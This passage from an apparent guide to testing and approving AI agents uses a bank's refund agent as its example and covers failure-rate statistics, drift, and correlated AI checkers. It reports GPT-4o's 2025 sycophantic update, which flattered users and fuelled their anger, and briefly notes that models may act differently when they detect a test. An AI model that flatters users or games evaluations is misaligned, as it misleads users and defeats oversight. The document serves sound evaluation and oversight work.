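Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence of reliability. The bank can estimate a failure rate, which is the share of complaints, as customers write them, that the agent gets wrong. If it tests 1,000 complaints and finds 20 errors, the estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.2% to 3.1%. A cautious approver compares the upper end of the interval with the limit. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting such limits before the runs begin and not merging the measures into one score.

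The case with no errors at all needs its own calculation, because "0%" is plainly too optimistic. Let p be the true failure rate. One trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bank wants enough trials that a system with failure rate p would get through them all no more than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for n gives

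n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

Ruling out a given failure rate with 95% confidence takes roughly three divided by that rate in test runs, all of which must pass. Twenty passes out of twenty rule out only failure rates above about 14%.

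These are minimum numbers of trials, and a good system can easily fail a test of that size. An agent that fails once in 2,000 complaints, half the limit of 1 in 1,000, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without an error. An agent that fails once in 10,000 still has only a 74% chance. The bank can plan for this by allowing one failure and running about 4,740 trials, but it has to choose that plan in advance. If it adds trials only when it dislikes the first result, an agent that fails once in 1,000 has more than a 5% chance of passing.

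### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the same mix of cases as real use, and that the system stays the same throughout. Learned systems make all three assumptions harder to meet.

Independence is the easiest assumption to get wrong. A bank with 300 past complaints may run each one ten times and report 3,000 trials. But those trials aren't independent, because a complaint that the agent handles badly once tends to go badly again. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) ran 87 tasks repeatedly with Anthropic's Sonnet model and found that 78% of the variation in scores was between tasks and 22% was between runs of the same task. With a correlation that high, a standard correction for clustered data shows that 3,000 runs of 300 complaints provide about as much information as 370 separate complaints. *Evaluating Local Language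 Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) ran fifteen tasks five times each and found that intervals that treated every attempt as independent were typically about 1.5 times too narrow.

Extra runs also can't test cases that were never in the set. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) notes that resampling, a common way to calculate intervals by drawing repeatedly from the observed cases, cannot produce an event that no case contained. If 2% of real complaints concern instant payments and none of the test complaints do, the agent could pass every test and still fail on every instant-payment complaint. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the general rule that a reliability figure belongs to a product in a particular environment, and at the time there was no known way to convert it for another.

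They also worried that a fix may introduce a new fault. The harm from a bad fix has no upper bound, so the only direct evidence that a repaired program is as good as before is another long run without failures. A prompt edit or a supplier's update may introduce a fault into the complaints agent in the same way. Strictly speaking, the 2,995 clean trials are evidence only for the version that passed them, and the count restarts after each change.

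### Succeeding every time

A failure rate that is low for one task can make at least one failure likely over a day's work. An agent that succeeds on 95% of tasks, each independently of the others, has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing twenty in a row. To have a 95% chance of completing all twenty, it would have to succeed on 99.7% of tasks.

Agent benchmarks usually measure how often an agent succeeds when it repeats the same task. The metric pass^k is the share of tasks an agent completes on all k attempts, while pass@k counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts succeeds. According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), the customer-service benchmark τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was 61% for a single attempt and 25% for all eight attempts.

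If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been 0.61⁸, or 2%. It was much higher because GPT-4o nearly always completed some tasks and nearly always failed others. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise warns that multiplying the single-run rate by itself works only if runs are independent.

The most useful recent data for a bank come from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a study from Microsoft and four universities. It introduces 507 office tasks in retail, hotel booking, car insurance, IT support at an online bank, and IT and staff support at a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, looks things up and changes records. A program then checks whether the databases ended up in the right state, with nothing else altered. Each model attempted each task twenty times.

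| Model | Success on one attempt | Success on all twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same success rate on a single attempt, but GPT-6 Astra completed roughly 240 of the tasks every time and Kimi-K3 only about 90. A bank would have good reason to prefer GPT-6 Astra, because its failures are concentrated in particular tasks that staff can identify and handle another way, whereas Kimi-K3's are spread over many tasks that it usually gets right. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, but that figure is of little use to a customer who gets one attempt.

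Part of the variation may come from the simulated user, whose replies can differ between runs, so these figures don't isolate the agent's own inconsistency. Real customers also vary, probably more than the simulated user does.

Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency separately from success. For each task, they take the share of runs that succeed, double it, subtract one and square the result. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, a task that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so the score has to be read alongside the success rate. Their broader reliability score combines consistency, robustness and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that large recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in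 reliability.

Repeated runs are also a practical way to sort the work. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. The bank could let the agent handle alone the kinds of complaint it always solves, send the kinds it never solves to staff, and assign its reviewers to the rest. It would need a fair number of runs to do this safely, because an agent that gets a complaint wrong one time in ten still has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

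### Comparing two versions

Change management needs a comparison more often than an absolute rate. Suppose the old version of the agent is right on 80% of complaints and the bank wants to notice if the new one falls to 77%, a loss about as large as the one Anthropic found in a single Claude Code evaluation. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80% chance of catching a real drop. If each version gets its own set of complaints, the number each needs is

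n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detecting a drop. The bank needs nearly 5,900 complaints in all. Because the difference is squared in the denominator, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many complaints.

The bank needs far fewer complaints if it runs both versions on the same ones. Only complaints that one version gets right and the other gets wrong then affect the comparison. If the new version breaks 6.5% of the cases and fixes 3.5%, the net loss is still three points, but about 870 complaints are enough. If it breaks 4% and fixes 1%, about 430 are enough. The reduction depends on how much the two versions' errors overlap. If their errors were independent, the versions would disagree on about a third of the cases, and the bank would again need roughly 2,940 complaints.

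In the bank's earlier comparison, the new version fixed 60 complaints out of 1,000 and broke 40, raising the total correct from 900 to 920. This is borderline evidence that the new version is better. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. If the bank had tested them on separate sets of 1,000 complaints, the same totals would have been weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about 12% of the time. An approver who signs because 920 is more than 900 is relying on a difference that may not exist.

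Some of the 40 newly broken cases may also be noise, so it helps to run each complaint several times on both versions and compare the number of successes. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* does this with a paired test that detects when a task goes from one success in three runs to two. *StagedWorkspace* (2026), a study of agents for office work, runs each task three times and resamples whole tasks, which keeps both versions' results on each task together.

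### Failures too rare to test for

All of this works for failure rates of 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. Some failures must be much rarer, and software engineers established decades ago that testing alone can't show that they are.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered aircraft software that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing that failure would take more than a million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also tried a shortcut, fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, six fixes cut the failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23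 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without one. To give even odds of a billion hours without a failure, they would first have to watch it run that long without one. Fixing bugs brings diminishing returns, because the bugs that cause failures most often show up first. When one command and control system was tested, total test time had to grow almost twelvefold to lengthen the average time between failures less than fourfold.

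Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) extended the argument to learned systems by applying the formula above to self-driving cars. Given the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To have an 80% chance of showing that the cars are 20% better, if they are, the same fleet would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

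Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, replied that the test could count crashes instead of deaths. Crashes are common enough that about a million miles of driving would be enough, which 100 cars could cover in a year. This works as long as crashes lead to deaths as often as they do now, and Bishop argues that they will because driverless cars will still have seat belts and airbags. A bank can similarly count wrong refunds of any size instead of waiting for a very large one. It then has to assume that the ratio of large errors to small ones stays steady, and nobody has shown that this is true for a learned system.

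Butler and Finelli describe an exception for systems that act rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system has to act only once a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, their million years of testing falls to about 16 months. A complaints agent is closer to this than to flight control, and the bank can run many copies at once. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, also argues that measuring reliability is feasible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. The obstacle for the bank may be checking the answers rather than computing time. Somebody has to decide whether each answer was right, and at two minutes each, 3 million answers take 100,000 hours. A bank with 50,000 complaints a year would also need 60 years to collect 3 million real ones.

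Simulation can supply the missing cases. Kalra and Paddock list it among the alternatives to road miles, along with scenario tests and pilot studies. Pilot studies build up evidence in public service, as Waymo has with its driverless miles. A simulator can run as many trials as the bank will pay for, but the results apply only to simulated customers, and the bank still has to show that real customers resemble them.

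Testing rare cases directly often takes far fewer trials than testing at random. Suppose one complaint in 1,000 comes from the relatives of a customer who has died, and the agent mishandles 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate of this failure is 1 in 100,000, and ruling out a rate that high with randomly chosen complaints would take about 300,000 trials. If the bank writes or collects only such complaints, 299 trials are enough. This method only works for categories of complaint that somebody has thought to test.

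The longest-established solution in safety engineering is to design the system around the software so that the software doesn't need to be that reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear power guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety mechanisms must provide any further reliability the system needs. Testing can still demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, with about 30,000 trials without a failure.

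The €50 limit on the complaints agent works the same way. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 complaints a year and the bank will accept €10,000 in expected losses from wrong refunds. If one mistake could cost €1 million, the agent would have to make it less than once in 10 million complaints, and showing that takes 30 million trials without a mistake. With refunds capped at €50, one mistake in 500 is tolerable, and 1,497 such trials are enough. The cap has to be in the payment software, where the model can't override it and an ordinary test can check it. The bank also needs a limit on total refunds per day, because the cap doesn't limit the number of wrong refunds. An update that made the agent refund everyone €50 would cost €5 million over the year.

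## Why can a system pass its tests and still fail in use?

Suppose the complaints agent completes 2,995 trials without an error, which is good evidence that it fails on fewer than 1 complaint in 1,000. It may still do badly in its first week of use. The trials may not have tested the behaviour that causes the trouble, or customers may have changed since somebody collected the test cases. More trials of the same kind would solve neither problem, because they would only give a more precise error rate for that kind of test.

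### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it agreed with users too readily. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this version got through review.

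To train such an update, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals, covering things such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour. This update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

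For example, suppose the main signal takes 3 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes happens to add 1.5. A flattering answer still loses 1.5 points with any one change, but it gains 1.5 with all three, so training makes flattery more common. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this.

OpenAI did test the combined version. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. Some expert testers who talked to the model reported that it "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of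 sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the release process didn't test for sycophancy. OpenAI gave the good evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' vague concerns and released the model.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it judged the new version partly by thumbs-up ratings, which training had just begun to reward. A model that had learned to earn those ratings would do well on the test. Adding more users would have narrowed the margin of error without changing the verdict. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the same week, blames too much focus on short-term feedback. A bank could repeat the mistake by judging its complaints agent on customer satisfaction, since an agent that refunds everybody would probably score highest.

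Change management worked much better than acceptance testing. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday its monitoring had made the problem clear. The company edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added a sycophancy evaluation to its release process and said it would sometimes run an "alpha" phase with volunteers. It also committed to blocking a release over deception, unreliability or personality problems, even when the A/B test looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or testers' opinions. The sycophancy evaluation guards against a fault that is already known. The commitment is a more general fix, because people can notice a problem before anyone has a way to measure it.

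In its account, OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had doubts about versions that turned out fine, so readers can't estimate how often the rule would delay a good update. If testers have doubts about every second update, staff will either delay half of all updates or learn to ignore the testers. A bank that adopts the rule should record each doubt before release and check later whether it was justified.

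Even a test that measures the right thing can mislead, because some models may behave differently when they can distinguish a test from real use.

### Equal scores, different models

Models that score equally well on tests can also behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on test cases drawn from the same source as the training data. Which one it produces can depend on an arbitrary choice such as the random seed, a number that determines the model's starting values and other chance elements of training.

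Researchers trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the altered ones.

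A medical example is closer to a buyer's situation. The researchers made ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the random starting values. The copies varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers looked closely at two copies whose predicted probabilities matched the actual rates of disease about equally well on the four familiar camera types, and found that they behaved quite differently on the new one. A hospital with that camera could have received either copy, and could not have determined from the standard test results which was better.

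Flawed training data cause a different problem from underspecification. If the data contain a shortcut, such as surgical ink around cancerous moles, every copy of the model will learn it, and one investigation will cover them all. When the training process is underspecified, each retraining can produce a model that behaves differently in use. The bank's next version may fail on cases that the last one handled well, even though the data, the method and the score are the same.

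The evidence on language models is less clear. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives an example in which two seeds both lead to 60% accuracy but only 20% of the predictions overlap. Two models that are each right 60% of the time must both be right on at least 20% of the questions, so the example may illustrate the extreme case and not a typical result. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs of language models and found that performance on standard tasks was largely stable across seeds. This is reassuring about average performance, but D'Amour's image classifiers were also stable on their standard test and diverged only on unusual inputs.

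A stress test helps by checking a specific behaviour that the average score does not reveal. D'Amour and colleagues describe several kinds that a bank could use. The bank can compare the complaints agent's results across groups, such as customers who write in different languages. It can test the agent on complaints that differ from the old ones in a known way, such as those about a new product. Or it can change one irrelevant detail of a complaint, such as the customer's name, and see whether the decision changes. Each test still depends on somebody thinking of the group, difference or detail to check.

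### How a good test goes out of date

Other failures come from changes in the world after the test. Inputs shift when the mix of cases changes but the right answer to each case stays the same, as when customers start writing about instant payments. Base rates shift when an outcome becomes more or less common, as when the share of fraudulent payments falls but fraud looks the same as before. The relation between input and outcome shifts when the right answer to the same case changes. For example, the bank may tighten its refund policy, so that a complaint that qualified for €20 in February no longer qualifies in March.

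A change in base rates can do more damage than expected. The table shows what happens to 100,000 payments when a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and raises a false alarm on 1% of the honest ones.

| | Fraud is 1% of payments | Fraud is 0.1% of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fraud caught | 900 | 90 |
| False alarms | 990 | 999 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 48% | 8% |

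The detector still tells fraud from honest payments just as well as before. But staff who used to find fraud in about half of its alerts now find it in one out of twelve, and they may stop looking carefully. Acceptance tests can miss this problem because testers often collect equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments to get enough fraud to study. On such a set, 99% of this detector's alerts would be correct.

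### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have had most of these problems with a single product. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The model was simple by today's standards, a formula whose weights came from past patients' records. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it.

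Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In 2021, a University of Michigan team reported an AUROC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at its own hospital. At the alert threshold the team chose, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis (67%). Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

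Much of the gap came from how Epic's own test defined sepsis and its onset. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model can do well on such a test by flagging patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over how to define the onset of sepsis.

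Jercich reports Epic's reply to the study in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic objected that the study used a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals should do first, and that its threshold was low enough to suit a rapid-response team but not ordinary doctors and nurses. Epic added that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. The objection about the threshold is fair for false alarms, although the threshold was within Epic's recommended range. It cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which doesn't depend on any threshold. Finding the 183 patients is a real benefit, but the model flagged 6,971 hospital stays to do it, or about 38 for each patient.

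Later studies mostly supported the Michigan team. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies of the original model and got an AUROC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, studied two emergency departments in Houston, where the alert caught 14.7% of the cases that arose within six hours and the median warning time was zero minutes.

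The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The daily share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Hospitals had 35% fewer patients, because they had cancelled planned operations, but 43% more alerts. The remaining patients were sicker, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. At Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. A change in inputs can therefore make a system unusable even if it stays accurate, because staff have limited time to respond.

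Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had all made that adjustment. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and this time the results supported Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. But the alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 across the sites. A threshold copied from one hospital to another could have missed many cases or given staff too many alerts.

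The four sites also show the effect of base rates. The model was best at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where its AUROC was 0.92 and it raised false alarms for only 4% of patients without sepsis. At Oregon Health & Science University, its AUROC was 0.85 and it raised false alarms for 12%. Yet only 20% of the alerts in Cleveland were correct, compared with 26% in Oregon. Sepsis was rarer in Cleveland, occurring in 1.8% of visits compared with 6.4% in Oregon, and this outweighed the model's greater accuracy there.

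### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and has one of the largest safety records of any learned system. But in 2026 it had to stop its freeway service twice because its cars kept driving into construction zones.

*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, reports that in April Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the filing, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, recalled the software on 3,871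 vehicles and gradually resumed the rides from late July.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and that Waymo again paused freeway rides in all its markets. The company said nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. Later that month it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The recalls also covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

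Over more than 270 million driverless miles to the end of June, Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Waymo puts the difference at 841 crashes, which implies its cars had about 185 where human drivers would have had more than 1,000. Independent evidence also shows a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a study of roughly 50 million miles in which Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06.

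The crash record is compatible with the ban because a car that drives through a closure without hitting anyone adds miles to the record but no crash. Each of these incidents therefore made the figures look slightly better. The record is also an average over all roads, and Waymo has carried passengers on California freeways only since November 2025. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions.

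California had reason to doubt that another software update would be enough, because the repairs after April and May failed to prevent the same kind of incident in November. The ban may lead to more deaths if it moves passengers from Waymo's cars to human drivers. That would be a strong argument against it if the crash record came from freeways and covered people working in closed lanes, but the record has little data on the danger at issue.

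California withdrew its approval only for the conditions in which Waymo's cars had failed. The company still provides more than half a million rides a week on city streets. It can return to California's freeways when it shows regulators that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

### Acceptance that expires

Organisations usually accept a system once and treat the decision as permanent. For a learned system, the approval should state which version passed, which kinds of cases the test included and in what proportions, and when the approval expires. The complaints agent's approval might last a year. If nobody has retested the agent on recent complaints by then, it goes back to proposing refunds for staff to approve.

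How long an approval should last depends on how quickly conditions change. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more case of sepsis and raised seven more false alarms than it had in the original period. An annual retest should detect such a slow decline. During the pandemic, however, the share of patients who triggered alerts more than doubled in about three weeks, far too fast for scheduled retests to catch. An approval therefore also needs triggers that end it early, such as a new model version, a new product, a policy change or a sudden jump in alerts.

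Retests need new cases because rerunning last year's complaints will show the bank whether the agent has changed, but not whether customers have. Old cases are still useful for comparing versions, so the bank should keep them as a separate set.

### Running beside the old process

Before the agent takes over, the bank can run it in parallel with its staff. The agent receives every complaint and records a decision, but customers see only what the staff decide. This tests the agent on current complaints in their true proportions, including kinds that no tester thought of. Reviewers can concentrate on cases where the agent and the staff disagree, though they should also sample some agreements, because both may be wrong. In a staged release, by contrast, some customers receive the new system's decisions.

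Parallel running can also continue after the change. When the four health systems switched to Epic's second version, they kept the first one running silently. This let Wong and colleagues compare both versions on the same patients, and they found the new one better at every site.

The researchers would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals needed alerts to care for patients. Alerts that reach doctors can change the results used to judge the model. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt those orders, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers checked for this and found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years.

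A silent trial avoids this problem, but customers can't react to decisions they never see, so the bank won't find out whether a generous agent leads them to invent complaints. A silent trial also might not have exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy, because somebody would still have had to look for it.

### Measuring drift

Once the system is live, the bank needs to know whether its cases still resemble the ones it tested. Lenders have long used a measure called the population stability index (PSI) to compare current loan applicants with those in the data behind a scoring model. To calculate it, divide the cases into groups and let eᵢ be the share in group i at acceptance and aᵢ the share now. Then

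PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Suppose 50% of complaints at acceptance concerned card fees, 30% transfer fees and 20% everything else. The shares are now 35%, 30% and 35%. Card fees contribute −0.15 × ln(0.70), or 0.05, transfer fees contribute nothing, and the rest contribute 0.15 × ln(1.75), or 0.08. The PSI is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means little change and one above 0.25 means a large change, so this shift is moderate. These limits have no fixed relation to how much harm a shift does.

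The PSI cannot detect a change in the relation between input and outcome. If the bank tightens its refund policy and customers keep sending the same complaints, the PSI stays at zero while the agent keeps applying the old policy. The bank has to catch this through change management, by treating a new policy as a change to the agent.

The population stability index (PSI) is also insensitive to changes in rare cases, even when those cases matter most. When fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.1%, the share of alerts that are correct drops from 48% to 8%. But the PSI for the split between fraudulent and honest payments is only 0.02, which counts as "little change" under the rule of thumb. For the 24 hospitals, the PSI for the share of patients who triggered alerts before and during the pandemic is about 0.10, at the edge of "little change", even though that surge led Michigan to switch the alerts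 off.

The formula fails for a brand-new kind of complaint because it would have to divide by that complaint's share at acceptance, which was zero. Analysts often avoid this by merging the new kind into a group such as "everything else", where it may go unnoticed. The bank should therefore also track simple counts, such as alerts per day, refunds per day, and complaints that fit no existing category. It should track staff complaints too, since nurses raised the alarm at Michigan.

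### Waiting for the truth

All these measures are indirect. The bank would rather know how often the system is wrong, but true outcomes arrive late. A customer may take weeks to notice and dispute a fraudulent payment. If the bank allows 60 days for disputes, it can't finish judging the detector's March decisions until the end of May. For a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, the wait can last years.

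Operators never learn the outcomes of some decisions. If the detector blocks a payment, the bank may never learn whether the payment was honest. If the complaints agent wrongly refuses a refund, many customers will give up without appealing, and the error will look like a closed case. An error rate based only on appeals would be too low, and would miss most of the errors affecting the customers least likely to appeal.

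The bank can shorten the wait by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the agent's answers. Suppose they check 100 complaints a week and raise an alarm if the agent got six or more wrong. If the agent's true error rate is 2%, a false alarm will occur about once every 15 months. If the rate rises to 6%, each week has a 56% chance of triggering the alarm, so the bank would typically notice within two weeks. The sample must be random because reviewing only appeals would miss errors that nobody disputes, and reviewing only the agent's least confident decisions would miss errors it makes with confidence.

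## Does a second AI checker count as an independent check?

The bank learns how often its complaints agent goes wrong by reviewing a sample each week, but this doesn't stop a wrong refund from going out. To stop wrong payments, banks have long used the maker-checker rule, a form of segregation of duties in which one employee enters a transaction and another approves it before any money moves. The agent proposes more refunds than staff can comfortably read, so the bank may be tempted to have a second model approve them.

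The rule is meant to keep any one party from moving money alone and to catch mistakes, since two people seldom make the same one. A second employee usually does both, but a second agent may do only one.

Access rights can secure the first aim. The maker's account can propose a refund but not pay it, and the checker's account can release a proposed refund but not create or edit one. The payment software enforces these limits regardless of which models the agents run on. The separation fails if one employee can edit both agents' prompts, or if both agents share an account. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a chain of agents can also merge traditionally separate roles into a single process.

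Separate access rights don't help with the second aim, catching mistakes, because two agents with separate accounts can still misread the same refund policy in the same way. They can catch each other's mistakes only if they make them on different complaints.

### What correlation costs

Let each checker miss a share p of the errors, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 they always coincide. The share of errors that gets past both is

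p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, together they miss 1% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 5.5% when the correlation is ρ = 0.5. The second checker catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − ρ) of the errors that the first misses, where p is each checker's miss rate.

| Correlation of misses | Errors that get past both | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
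|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, a second check still removes nearly half of the remaining errors, which may well justify its cost. But a bank that assumes the checks are independent will underestimate its risk, expecting 1% of errors to get through when the true figure is more than 5%.

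### Programs written separately fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when some proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions at once and taking the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depended on the versions failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a missile-defence system and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and each of the others was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than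 independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) with 48 programs that AI agents wrote using various models and three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against about 115 expected by chance. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed less than once.

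Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. At the bank, an unclear refund policy could likewise mislead both the maker and the checker, even if they had nothing else in common.

### Language models share mistakes

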